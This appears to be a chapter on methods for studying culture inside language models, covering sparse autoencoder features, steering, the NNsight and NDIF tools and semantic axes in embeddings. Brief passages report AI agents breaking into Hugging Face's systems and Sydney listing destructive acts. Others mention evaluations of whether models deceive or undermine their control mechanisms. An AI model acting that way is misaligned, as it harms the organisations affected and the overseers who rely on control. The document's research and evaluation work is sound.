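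Either method needs the right strength. Claude typically produced nonsense, such as the same token over and over, when a feature was clamped to 100 times its maximum. Anthropic found in a follow-up that 29 features related to social bias and political ideology shared a "sweet spot" of steering strength. Limits also differ between models. The sycophancy experiments in *The Geometry of Yes*, which measured strength relative to the size of the activations, used values up to 0.5 for Qwen 2.5 32B but mostly stayed within 0.2 for Gemma 3 27B to keep it stable.

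The flattery experiment is good evidence that the feature can cause praise. It is weaker evidence about Claude's ordinary behavior, because the researchers set the feature far beyond any value they had observed. To find out whether the feature causes everyday flattery, they would have to set it to zero in conversations where Claude flatters someone without steering, and see whether the flattery stops.

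### Features are not output nodes

Pilati and colleagues wrongly describe this experiment as locking one "output node" of Claude's neural network at a time. A language model's output nodes would be its scores for the possible next tokens. If researchers locked the score for "brilliant" at a high value, the model would write "brilliant" repeatedly. Anthropic's team instead intervened halfway through the model, and the remaining layers turned the change into whole sentences that suited the conversation.

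Moreover, Templeton and colleagues locked an item in a dictionary that a separate network had learned, not a node of Claude. Finally, the editors write that the model always added sycophantic praise, whereas Templeton and colleagues illustrate the effect with one exchange. The editors are still right that researchers can study a model by intervening in it. But their claim that the result describes the model on its own terms is harder to defend, because the terms come from a second network that people designed and trained.

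### How far the terms are the model's own

The claim has some support, because nobody tells a sparse autoencoder which concepts to find. Templeton and colleagues point to research on a small model that had learned to play the board game Othello. Researchers first looked for a representation of whether each square held a black or a white piece. The model instead represented whether the piece belonged to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent. A sparse autoencoder would not have started from the wrong assumption, though it could still have missed the model's actual representation. Robert Aizi, whose report they cite, used sparse autoencoders on an Othello model and found only 9 of 180 features for the state of the board.

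Some of Claude's features group things in ways that few people would have planned. One was active on a misspelled variable in code, on division by zero and on a line of code asserting that 1 equals 2. It was not active on the same misspelling in an English sentence.

The team also asked Claude questions about itself, such as "How do you feel?", and discarded features that were also active on a question about the weather. The remaining features concerned people who say they are fine without meaning it, ghosts and souls, entrapment, AI that escapes human control, and employees in service jobs. Templeton and colleagues concluded that Claude's representation of itself as an assistant draws on common tropes about AI. They warned against concluding more, since a feature for emotions might be active when Claude tells a user that it has none. For a scholar of culture, these categories are more interesting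 than the name of the country whose survey answers are closest to the model's, and no questionnaire would have included them.

The researchers still made decisions at every stage. Their choice of dictionary size determined how finely the features divided concepts. The smallest dictionary has one San Francisco feature, which corresponds to two features in the middle dictionary and eleven in the largest. None of these is the true number of San Francisco concepts in Claude. The researchers also chose λ, which sets the balance between accuracy and sparsity, and acknowledged that they had no principled way to tell whether that balance was right.

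The choice of text also affects which concepts the dictionary captures. Claude could list all the London boroughs, but the team found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Concepts that people mention often were much more likely to have a feature. The team estimated that a concept occurring once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working features. A model may therefore encode a lot about a small community's customs that the dictionary misses. Anyone who treats the dictionary as an inventory of the model's culture will underestimate how much the model encodes about subjects people seldom write about.

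The team then had to decide which features to look for and publish. They mostly wrote prompts on topics that interested them and inspected the features that became active. Because they worked on AI safety, their appendix lists dozens of features about weapons, deception and dangerous AI. Under politics, it lists three: support for Donald Trump, criticism of the left or Democrats, and criticism of the right or Republicans. The list shows only what researchers at an American company found and thought relevant, not that Claude represents all politics in American party terms.

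Choosing the most active features would not have been neutral either. When the team asked Claude to complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, it correctly gave Sacramento. The team switched off active features one at a time and found that the features for California and the Los Angeles Lakers were among the five with the greatest effect on this answer. Ranked by activity, the Lakers feature was 70th and the California feature 97th.

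Lastly, features have to be described in words. Claude wrote most of the descriptions in the appendix, and people wrote the rest. "Sycophantic" is a judgment about sincerity and rank, and readers who know other conventions of praise might choose a different word for the same examples. The phrase "on the model's own terms" is therefore too strong. Training produces groupings that nobody specified, but people influence how fine those groupings are, choose some of them and name them.

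### Cultural interpretability

Anthropologists could also bring human concepts to a model deliberately. Jones, Satran and Satyanarayan (2024), in *Toward Cultural Interpretability*, propose that linguistic anthropologists and computer scientists jointly study how models internally represent the relationship between language and culture. They suggest three themes. Relativity concerns how languages differ in what they make speakers express, as some languages require speakers to mark how they know what they report. Variation covers dialects, registers and personal styles within a language. Indexicality is how word choice points to a social role or relationship, as when a casual greeting marks two people as friends.

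Their demonstration, however, analyzes a conversation. In February 2023, the journalist Kevin Roose published a long exchange in which Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine Bing, declared its love for him. Jones and colleagues read the transcript as conversation analysts would, setting aside the inner states of both parties. When Roose asked for Sydney's internal code name, it declined, apologized and gave a reason, which is how a considerate speaker refuses according to politeness theory. Roose ignored several of Sydney's questions without apologizing. Sydney also kept repeating his phrases, clumsily at first and later with some wit. After he accused it of "love-bombing", it replied that it wanted to "love-learn" him.

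Jones and colleagues conclude that the underlying model has learned representations of politeness, genre and other parts of competent conversation. The transcript is good evidence that Sydney could talk in culturally appropriate ways, but it cannot show how the model represents politeness, or whether a single representation covers everything the theory means by the word. They acknowledge that, without examining the model's pathways, explanations of why Sydney declared its love "remain conjectural".

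Sydney twice listed destructive acts, and each time the list vanished. Jones and colleagues compare this to "repair", in which a speaker corrects herself to keep a conversation on track. Roose thought a safety override had removed the text. If a separate filter did so, the deletion is not evidence of what the language model had learned.

An open-weight model would allow a better test. Researchers could record its internal activations for refusals with and without an apology, in several languages, and check whether the same direction separates the two kinds of refusal in every language. They could then add that direction to the activations to see whether the model's refusals become more polite. This study would examine the model's internals, but its categories would come from a theory about people. De Seta's probes do not examine the model's activations, and they do not measure it against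 any human group. Pilati and colleagues treat the inside of a model as the natural place for a native method, but the choice of where to look is separate from the choice of whose categories to use.

### Social physics or interpretation

How much these human choices matter depends partly on what social science is for. In August 2026, *Sociologica* published a debate on whether AI will turn social science into a "social physics" that discovers laws of society, as the 19th-century philosopher Auguste Comte hoped, or strengthen it as an interpretive discipline. *Social Physics, or the Interpretative Turn?* (Marres, 2026) introduces the contributions, which are about AI in social research generally, but several of their arguments also apply to the study of features.

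According to Marres, Törnberg and Uitermark object to the idea that collective life reduces to basic elements and rules. A dictionary of 34 million features could easily encourage that idea by making each culture look like a particular mixture of features. They argue that society has no unchanging laws, because people act on what they learn about it and so change the norms that guide them. A model's weights stay fixed only because training stopped at some point, so a political direction in those weights is better treated as a historical document than as a law of politics.

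They are nevertheless optimistic about generative AI, because it forces computational researchers to deal with meaning. Friese (2026), in *Interpretivism and AI*, is more doubtful. She criticizes computational grounded theory, a method by the sociologist Laura Nelson, for presenting the measurement of meaning as interpretation. She doesn't object to measurement, but wants researchers to call it that. By her standard, the ratings from 0 to 3 that Claude gave to labels are measurements of how well a label such as "sycophantic praise" matches a line of dialogue. Someone still has to read the scene to work out what the flatterer hopes to gain or whether the emperor believes the praise.

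Friese also rejects the idea that a researcher can approach data as a blank slate. Some grounded theorists used to recommend postponing the literature review to avoid bias, which she considers both impractical and unwise. Calling a sparse autoencoder "unsupervised" can similarly make it seem free of bias. Instead of trying to remove bias, Friese would have researchers practice reflexivity, which means examining how they and their tools shape the result. In a study of YouTube videos about self-driving cars, Marres and her group found that the platform's infrastructure had shaped their analysis, and Friese wants researchers to investigate such effects.

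For work with features, this would mean publishing the search prompts and the rejected features, repeating the analysis with dictionaries of different sizes, and asking people from different backgrounds to label the same examples. Templeton and colleagues did part of this when they compared three dictionaries, described how they searched, and listed which team members found which groups of features.

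In a review in the same issue, Solaroli and Garzonio call accounts that reveal a model's weights and parameters legitimate but "merely technical", and ask for more attention to what people expect of AI and why they trust it. Although a dictionary cannot explain why a user believes a flattering chatbot, it can help explain the flattery, which is also part of the user's relationship with the chatbot.

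Two other contributors, Gane and Burrows, see the spread of AI in social science as first a question of political economy and then one of method. Claude 3 Sonnet illustrates their point. Anthropic owned the model, chose the features and published the results, but withheld the model's size and the units on some plots for safety and competitive reasons. A sociologist who doubted the label "sycophantic praise" could not clamp the feature herself and would have to try a similar experiment on an open-weight model.

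## Tools for opening a model

To try the flattery experiment on an open-weight model, a sociologist would need the model's weights, a machine with enough memory to run it, and software that can read or change the numbers passed from one layer to the next. The weights and software are usually free to download, but most scholars lack a machine with enough memory.

### How much memory a model needs

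Developers commonly publish weights as 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each, so a model needs about two gigabytes (GB) of memory for every billion weights. To run at a reasonable speed, the model needs this memory to be on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that can do many multiplications at once.

| Model | Number of weights | Memory for the weights | Hardware that could hold them |
|---|---|---|---|
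| GPT-2, smallest version | 124 million | 0.25 GB | Any recent laptop |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 16 GB | One large consumer graphics card |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 140 GB | Two data-center GPUs of 80 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 810 GB | Eleven data-center GPUs of 80 GB |

Activations take some additional memory. Rounding the weights to 4 bits cuts the memory they need to about a quarter, but it also changes the activations slightly, so a researcher who does this should check that her result doesn't depend on the rounding.

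In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) explain that models with more than about 70 billion weights also demand more engineering, because researchers have to split them across several machines and adapt their experiments to the split. They looked at 184 papers on model internals and recorded the score of the largest open-weight model in each on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% used models that scored below 40%, although much better open models were available.

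Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues attribute this partly to engineering barriers. Some of the researchers may also have preferred small models because they are convenient for trying out a new method. That is a poor reason for a scholar of culture to use one. A model that barely beats guessing on an exam has probably learned little about the funeral customs of two neighboring regions. If its activations don't distinguish those customs, a better model's activations still might.

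### Sending an experiment to a shared server

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) lets researchers experiment on large open models without hosting them. Northeastern University developed it with a $9 million award from the US National Science Foundation, according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*. The models run on GPUs at the University of Illinois, and researchers submit experiments through NNsight, a free Python library.

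NNsight records the lines in a marked block of code as a list of operations, called an intervention graph, instead of running each line immediately. The list specifies which of the model's numbers to read, what to calculate from them and where to put the results. If the researcher sets `remote=True`, NNsight sends the list to the NDIF server as a text file. The server runs the model on the researcher's sentence, carries out the listed operations between the model's own steps, and then returns only the values marked with `.save()`.

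Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues demonstrate this with Llama 3.1 8B and the prompt "The truth is the". Three lines of code set three neurons in a middle layer to 10 at the last token, and the model continues with "lie" instead of "truth". Within one run, such code can use numbers from layer 5 to change layer 10, but not the reverse, because the model runs layer 5 first.

Calculating on the server also avoids moving a lot of data. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and computes 16,384 numbers per token in each layer, so a text of 1,000 tokens produces about 4 gigabytes of activations. Downloading them would take over a minute at 60 megabytes a second, the network speed in one of Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' tests. If the researcher needs only the average for one layer, NDIF can compute it and send back 16,384 numbers, or about 33 kilobytes. Petals, an earlier service that spreads a model over many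 contributors' machines, has to send activations to the researcher's computer and back to change them. It was about as fast as NDIF at running a model, but much slower when the experiment changed activations.

Several researchers can share one loaded copy of a model at once when each researcher's changes apply only to their own requests. Anthropic's internal tool, Garçon, runs whatever code a researcher writes, which makes sharing unsafe, so each user needs a separate copy.

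NDIF's *Get Started* mentions various sizes of Llama 3.1 and models from the DeepSeek-R1 family. The examples in NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* also include OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20B, the older GPT-J and the image generator FLUX.1-Schnell. The selection changes, and a status page lists what is available. Llama 3.1 dates from July 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 from January 2025, so both are old by the standards of late 2026. Researchers can ask NDIF to load other open models, including checkpoints (versions saved during training).

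NDIF's *The Fabric* restricts the service's publicly funded hardware to educational and research users with a US affiliation or collaborator. The Digital Methods Initiative in Amsterdam would therefore need a US collaborator. Otherwise, it could run NNsight on its own machines or even set up its own version of NDIF. The software for both is free, but it would have to pay for the GPUs.

If NDIF closed, another team with enough computer memory could still repeat an experiment, because NNsight can save the experiment as a file and the models can be downloaded elsewhere.

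### A small session

Suppose a linguist wants to know whether a model represents polite and casual speech differently. With NNsight, she could proceed as follows.

1. She chooses the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, so that post-training has not yet taught the model an assistant's manners. It has 32 layers and computes 4,096 numbers per token in each.
2. She runs two sentences through the model: "Good evening, madam. Please sit down" and "Hey, mate. Just sit down". Both end in "down", so any difference in the activations for that word must come from the words before it.
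3. She saves the activations for "down" after layer 16, halfway through the model.
4. She subtracts the casual list from the polite one. If each list had only three numbers, say (2, 5, 1) for polite and (2, 1, 4) for casual, the difference would be (0, 4, −3).
5. She gives the model a neutral opening, "The waiter came to our table and said", and adds the difference to the activations after layer 16 at every token. This is the simpler of the two kinds of steering, and she has to try several strengths.
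6. She compares the probabilities of the next words with and without the change. If "good" goes from 10% to 25% and "hey" from 6% to 2%, the waiter has become more polite.

The result would be encouraging, but the direction may encode more than politeness. One sentence addresses a woman in the evening and the other probably a man at no particular time, so the direction may also encode gender or time of day. The linguist should average the differences over dozens of pairs with varied settings and addressees. She should also test subtracting the direction, which ought to make the waiter more casual, and adding a random direction of the same length, which ought to make him neither more polite nor more casual. If the random direction works equally well, she has only shown that disturbing the model changes its output.

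NDIF recommends developing an experiment on a small model and then running the same code on a large one. The linguist may be able to reuse her code, but she would have to look for a suitable layer again, because layer 16 is halfway through Llama 3.1 8B but only an eighth of the way through the 405B version.

### Ready-made dictionaries

A researcher who, unlike the linguist, has no particular concept in mind can use a sparse autoencoder to see which concepts the model distinguishes. Training one takes far more text and computing power than the session above, but several groups have published theirs. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope in 2024, a collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for its open-weight Gemma 2 models. They cover every layer of the versions with 2 and 9 billion weights. Gemma Scope 2 followed in December 2025 for the Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion weights.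 Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai published Llama Scope for Llama 3.1 8B, and the American company Goodfire released a sparse autoencoder for the larger Llama 3.3 70B.

A dictionary works only for the model, and the part of that model, whose activations it was trained to reconstruct. Scholars who rely on ready-made dictionaries are therefore limited to models for which someone has published one. Comparing models from two countries requires a dictionary for each. Feature 500 in one dictionary has nothing to do with feature 500 in the other, so the researcher has to match features by reading examples or comparing when they are active.

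Neuronpedia, a free website, lets people browse many of these dictionaries. Each feature's page shows the texts that activate it most, with the relevant words highlighted, and usually a label written by a language model. Visitors can search the labels, enter a sentence to see which features become active, and steer some of the models in the browser. Searching for "wedding" is a quick way to start, but it finds only features whose labels mention something similar. Entering descriptions of weddings from several countries can also turn up features with odd or mistaken labels, which may be more interesting.

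For scholars who want to learn the methods, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides code notebooks that reproduce key findings from the research it surveys.

### Interfaces for readers who do not program

NDIF also has a web application, Workbench, for running experiments without writing code. In *Interpretative Interfaces*, Benabdallah (2026), a design researcher at the University of Washington, wants to go further by letting people who do not program read a model's layers as they would read a difficult text. Most tools for explaining AI tell the user what the system did. Benabdallah argues that such explanations tend to end the user's inquiry, while interpretation lets it continue and depends on working directly with the material.

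Benabdallah bases her proposed interface on the history of the book. Early medieval manuscripts were heavy, had no spaces between words and used scripts that few people could read. Better scripts, paper and binding made books easier to use, but she considers the margins just as important, because readers could write in them. In her interface, a user selects a token, watches its position change from layer to layer as the model processes the context, and can attach notes to it at particular layers. She calls the result a "glossed model", after the glosses that medieval readers wrote between the lines.

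For instance, a reader could follow "bank" in "The river bank was" from layer to layer and mark where it seems to settle among words about water. The interface would have to show 768 dimensions on a flat screen, which can mislead. On a map that shows only the first two coordinates, points at (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 9) coincide, although they are far apart. More careful projections still leave out a great deal. Benabdallah's response is that no single picture is correct, and she is designing a "swatchbook" of alternatives, including strata, constellations and grids. Several pictures would help readers notice such distortions, though some will preserve distances better than others.

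The proposal is also more convincing about reading a model than about manipulating it. Following a token and annotating it leaves the model unchanged. A reader who thinks that "bank" has acquired its riverbank sense by layer 6 could test this by replacing its activations there with those from "The savings bank was" and seeing whether the next word changes. Benabdallah wants users to intervene in this way, but she describes following a token in more detail than any other action. As of March 2026, the project had a prototype based on the smallest GPT-2 but had not yet held the workshops in which scientists, teachers and artists would try it. It is therefore unknown whether such an interface helps people understand a model better.

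### Who can look inside the closed models

None of these tools works on closed models, which include the most capable ones. Most open models are also released without their training texts, so the linguist could not tell whether Llama learned politeness mainly from novels, customer service emails or film subtitles.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that companies could offer access like NDIF's without giving up their secrets, because the weights would stay on the company's servers and researchers would send in experiments and receive only the saved results. They encourage companies to do this but warn that people could use such access to find and exploit a model's weaknesses. A company might also worry that activations reveal something about how it built the model. It could reduce both risks by returning only summaries, such as averages over many sentences, which would be enough for the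 linguist.

In late 2026, the companies did give a few outsiders access to their internal systems, but for safety evaluations. Public concern had grown after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems that summer. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The company explained that some information relevant to safety is too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish, so outside evaluators should see the evidence and report their conclusions.

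NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. METR can publish without approval, but Anthropic may require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing what they cover. This arrangement may still not suit a study of activations, which is hard to plan without knowing how many layers a model has and what each computes.

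OpenAI announced its own program with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Depending on the evaluation, these organizations may receive model checkpoints, source code and training data, according to a statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire's task is the closest to the research described here because its staff will analyze models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but Goodfire will also publish some of its work.

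The other assignments are narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the mechanisms that control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for behaviors such as deception and manipulation.

Critics noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors have very narrow scopes and cannot read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships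 with the assessors. Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of organizations but agreed that the program falls short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

Cultural researchers have nothing comparable. The assignments the two companies have announced concern dangerous capabilities, deception and control, not how a model represents religions or social classes. But cultural researchers do have NDIF and downloadable models, which let them choose their own questions and publish the answers without asking a company. The six people from METR had to negotiate for much of that freedom.

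If Anthropic admitted a cultural project, it would probably start at the lowest of the three levels of access that NDTV describes. Evaluators at that level carry out a narrowly defined investigation and need the company's approval to publish. A sociologist might therefore be unable to publish a finding that embarrassed the company, such as that Claude represents some nation's customs mainly through tourist clichés.

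## Cultural dimensions in a model's embeddings

Sociologists could once easily examine the internals of language models, because the models were small enough to download or to train on texts the researchers chose. In *The Geometry of Culture* (2019), Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans used such models to trace what Americans associated with social class over the twentieth century.

Their models were word embeddings, a simpler predecessor of the embedding table in GPT-2. They made most of them with word2vec, a 2013 program that learns to predict words from their neighbors in a text. Each word gets a single list of typically 300 numbers, which stays the same in every sentence.

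### Building an axis from pairs of words

Subtracting the list for "poverty" from the list for "affluence" gives a direction that runs from poor to rich. In an embedding trained on Google News, adding this difference to "hockey" leads to a point near "lacrosse". A single pair also differs in ways that have nothing to do with money, so Kozlowski and colleagues average several pairs, including rich/poor and prosperous/bankrupt. With *N* pairs, the axis is:

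d = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ⁺ − pᵢ⁻)

Here pᵢ⁺ is the list for the richer word in pair *i*, and pᵢ⁻ is the list for the poorer one. The position of any other word *w* on this axis is the cosine of the angle between *w* and *d*:

cos(w, d) = (w · d) / (‖w‖ ‖d‖)

The numerator is the dot product of the two lists, the same operation attention applies to a query and a key, and the denominator is the product of their vector lengths. The result is 1 for a word whose vector points exactly toward wealth, −1 for one that points exactly toward poverty, and 0 for one at a right angle to the axis.

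Suppose each word had only three numbers, all invented for this example. "Rich" is (4, 1, 2), "poor" is (0, 1, 1), "affluence" is (3, 2, 0) and "poverty" is (−1, 2, 1). The two differences are (4, 0, 1) and (4, 0, −1). Their average is (4, 0, 0), because the third numbers cancel out. If "golf" is (3, 4, 0), its position is 12 / (5 × 4) = 0.6. "Boxing" at (−1, 2, 2) gets −4 / (3 × 4), or about −0.33, and "baseball" at (0, 3, 4) gets 0. The researchers also first rescale every word's list to a length of 1, a step omitted here to keep the numbers whole.

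In the Google News embedding, golf, tennis and volleyball fall on the rich side, boxing and camping on the poor side, and baseball and basketball near the middle. Real cosines are usually much closer to zero than the invented ones because most directions in a space with so many dimensions are almost at right angles to each other, so even a value of 0.25 is notable.

The same calculation works for many other properties. *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features* (Grand, Blank and colleagues, 2022) applied it to objects, with axes for qualities such as size and danger. But the researcher always decides in advance which distinction to measure. An affluence axis can only arrange words from poor to rich, so it can't reveal a grouping that nobody expected, as a sparse autoencoder might.

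### Checking the axes against surveys

Kozlowski and colleagues asked 398 people in the United States to rate 59 items, such as steak, on scales from 0 to 100 for class, gender and race. They compared the average ratings with the items' positions in four embeddings, trained on news, web pages, Wikipedia and books. In the 2018 preprint of *The Geometry of Culture*, the correlations range from 0.78 to 0.90 for gender, from 0.40 to 0.60 for class and from 0.17 to 0.70 for race.

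A correlation of 0.9 means that the axis accounts for about 81% of the variation in the ratings, and one of 0.4 means 16%. The method therefore works well for gender and roughly for class, but its accuracy for race depends heavily on the training text. The lowest correlation came from the embedding trained on books, many of them technical or scientific, which may contain few racial associations. The team also lowercased those books, which left only four usable word pairs for the race axis instead of six.

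Joseph and Morgan (2020) compared embeddings with surveys on seventeen dimensions of social meaning and likewise found a much closer match for gender than for race. The two-ended axis may be part of the problem. *Whose Centre Holds?* (2026) points out that such an axis assumes that its poles are symmetrical and equally informative. American writers have often named a character's race only when the character was not white, so the word "white" may reveal little about how they portrayed white people.

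*Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space* (2024) combines the word lists with human ratings to reduce the noise in both. This is useful for studying the present, but not for studying a period such as 1900, whose readers can no longer be surveyed.

An association in an embedding can match survey responses perfectly and still be false. Both the survey respondents and the embedding placed techno toward the white end of the axis, although music historians trace it partly to Black artists in Detroit in the 1980s. The embedding reflects what people associate with techno, which is what a sociologist of culture usually wants to know, but those associations misrepresent the music's history.

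### Comparing decades and countries

Surveys made the method credible, but it appealed to researchers mainly because they could train one embedding per group or period and compare them. To study class, Kozlowski and colleagues trained a separate model on the books of each decade from 1900 to 1999. The words that marked someone as rich or poor kept changing, while the relations among affluence, status, cultivated taste and other dimensions of class changed little. The exception was education, which became tightly linked to affluence, independently of its link to cultivated taste.

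The preprint also compares American and British books from 1890 to 1910. "Cotton" was strongly associated with wealth in the American books but not in the British ones. India and Africa had strongly feminine associations in British text and more neutral ones in American text, which fits postcolonial scholars' argument that colonizers depicted their colonies as feminine. "Tenement" was associated with poverty only in the American books, because the British did not use the word for crowded urban housing. Recognizing this as a difference in vocabulary took a historian's knowledge.

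To distinguish such differences from chance variation in sampling, the preprint proposes training 20 embeddings on random samples of the texts and dropping the highest and lowest results. If a word's position varies widely among the rest, its position is not consistent across the texts. This test can't correct for the absence of books that no library kept or that Google never scanned.

### The same axes in a large language model

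The method is harder to apply to large language models because a word's activations change with its context. *Discovering Differences in the Representation of People using Contextualized Semantic Axes* (2022) adapted the axes to BERT, an earlier Google model whose activations also vary with context, and used them to study Wikipedia's descriptions of occupations and fourteen years of discussion in extremist men's communities.

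Kozlowski then tested the method on open-weight language models in two studies. In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025), Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline used the embedding table, where each token still has one fixed list of numbers. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026), Kozlowski and Boutyline used the activations in deeper layers. They put each word into four short prompts, such as a request to define it, and averaged the resulting activations.

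Both studies built each axis from ten pairs of opposites and compared the results with a survey of 1,750 people, roughly representative of the US population. The survey reused 360 words from a 1958 study, in which 30 college students had rated them on scales such as hard/soft and good/bad. About 24 survey respondents rated each word on each scale.

| | Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline | Kozlowski and Boutyline |
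|---|---|---|
| Part of the model | Embedding table | Activations 30% or 50% of the way through |
| Main models | Gemma 3 1B, 12B and 27B | Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B |
| Words and scales | 301 words, 28 scales | 360 words, 32 scales |
| Correlation with ratings, by scale | 0.3 to 0.7 | Above 0.3 to above 0.8 |
| Share of variation in the words' positions on three components | 40% to 55% | More than 70% |
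| The same share if the scales were unrelated | About 11% | About 9% |

Judging by the correlations, the method still works, though less evenly than it did in the best results for gender in the older embeddings. On the weakest scales, an axis accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in people's ratings, too little to place a single word reliably. The Gemma models were also assistants rather than base models, so post-training may have shifted some words' positions.

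### How few dimensions the ratings need

The 28 or 32 scales overlap a lot. For example, people who call something soft also tend to call it kind. In the 1950s, the psychologist Charles Osgood found that ratings on dozens of scales mostly reduce to three dimensions, which he called evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (lively or still). Researchers find such dimensions with principal components analysis, which replaces many overlapping scales with a few new ones called components that preserve as much of the variation as possible.

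In all three Gemma models, the first component ran from bad to good, as it did in the survey. The second ran from "blank" and "bland" to "colorful" and "savory", which is more like vibrancy than Osgood's potency. The third was close to activity. In the Llama models, too, only the first component closely matched its human counterpart. Kozlowski and Boutyline found a better match when they compared the three components as a set. That match is weaker evidence, because their technique first finds the combinations of components that fit each other best and then measures the fit.

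They also analyzed the axes themselves, without projecting any words onto them. This is a harder test because the result can't depend on which words the survey contained. Three components still accounted for over 45% of the variation in the smaller Llama and over 33% in the larger one.

These results seem to conflict with the 2018 preprint, which warned against reducing an embedding to a few dimensions, but they cover much less of what an embedding encodes. The preprint's figures for the Google News embedding cover everything it encodes about all its words, including grammar and subject matter. The largest component held only 3.65% of that variation, and the gender axis only 0.57%. The later studies analyze a few dozen scales, many of which express approval or disapproval. The 2019 article notes that the three dimensions captured relatively little when Osgood's team deliberately chose unrelated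 scales.

The general impression that a word makes has few dimensions, in both language models and people, but the models do not reduce culture to three dimensions. A researcher who finds that a model places some group near "bad", "sick" and "ugly" may have measured the same association three times.

### What happens when a word moves

Overlap between axes also affects what a model writes. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline asked Gemma to choose between opposites, for instance whether it associated "winter" more with "kind" or "cruel". They then pushed the embedding of "winter" toward "beautiful" by 35% of its length, rescaled it to its original length and asked again. Gemma became more likely to choose "kind".

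Geometry predicts this. If the axes for beauty and kindness have a cosine of 0.3, moving a word 0.35 along the beauty axis also moves it 0.3 × 0.35, or about 0.1, along the kindness axis. Across all pairs of axes, the side effects grew with the cosine. They averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs in the smallest Gemma.

Kozlowski and Boutyline found the same pattern when they steered the Llama models' activations. They changed the activations only at the word under discussion, so the change had to pass through the later layers to affect the answer. Side effects were much weaker in the 70B model, but the intended effects were also about ten times weaker. The side effects were probably weaker because the large model is less sensitive to steering in general, rather than because its concepts are further apart.

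These experiments provide better evidence than the correlations do that a model uses the positions on these axes, because changing a position changed the answer. They also suggest that steering a model toward a social identity may bring along whatever the model associates with that identity, so the researcher should measure several other scales as well. When Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline mathematically removed the overlap from the embeddings, the average correlation with human ratings fell by about 20%, which suggests that the overlap is part of what the words mean to people.

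### Whose culture a foundation model contains

All the ratings in these studies came from people in the United States. The correlations therefore show that the models' associations resemble American averages, but not that they resemble those averages more than Indian or Brazilian ones. Nelson and Einhorn argue in *Quantifying Culture from Embeddings to Generation* that the problem has a more fundamental cause than the choice of survey.

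Nelson and Einhorn write that when sociologists trained an embedding on one known collection, "the corpus was the perspective". Nelson had earlier trained an embedding on narratives from the nineteenth-century US South, and combined the lists for race and gender to locate Black women and white women. Both groups were closer to the domestic sphere than men were, but Black women were more strongly associated with the economy and white women with culture. Because the collection came from a known society, she could relate these differences to slavery and to unequal access to cultural institutions.

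A foundation model combines texts from many societies and centuries into a perspective that no person holds. Suppose nine tenths of the texts about cotton associate it with wealth, at 0.4 on the affluence axis, and one tenth associate it with forced labor and poverty, at −0.2. Their average is 0.34, and a researcher who saw only that number would not learn that some writers associated cotton with forced labor and poverty. Actual training does not average texts this simply.

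Nelson and Einhorn fear that better models will make this worse. They draw on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that capable models converge on similar internal representations. The more text and tasks a model has to handle, the fewer representations suit all of them. Larger models are better at finding those representations, and training favors simple ones. If the hypothesis is right, models will become less accurate about particular people even as they get better at describing humanity in general.

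Nelson and Einhorn's evidence for lost variety comes mostly from what models write. Chatbots that answer surveys in the role of different people give a much narrower range of answers than real populations do. Post-training could cause that narrowness, and the activations may still encode the differences. Nelson and Einhorn accept this possibility, and their first provisional remedy is to recover a perspective by steering, as researchers have tried with political viewpoints. They used steering on Neuronpedia to make a Gemma model catlike, but they doubt that it will be easy to recover a far more complicated outlook, such as a nineteenth-century abolitionist's. Their second remedy is to train a new model only on texts from one period or community, though such texts also contain conflicting views.

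Both remedies need a way to check whether the perspective is authentic. A historian would notice a skyscraper that had not yet been built, but modern moral reasoning in old-fashioned words is harder to notice. People alive today can at least correct a model's account of them.

The objection is strongest for questions about how groups differ and weaker for associations that most writers share. The contrast with older embeddings is also less sharp than Nelson and Einhorn suggest. One of the four embeddings in the 2018 preprint came from Common Crawl, a scrape of millions of web pages by unidentified writers, and it had the highest correlation for gender.

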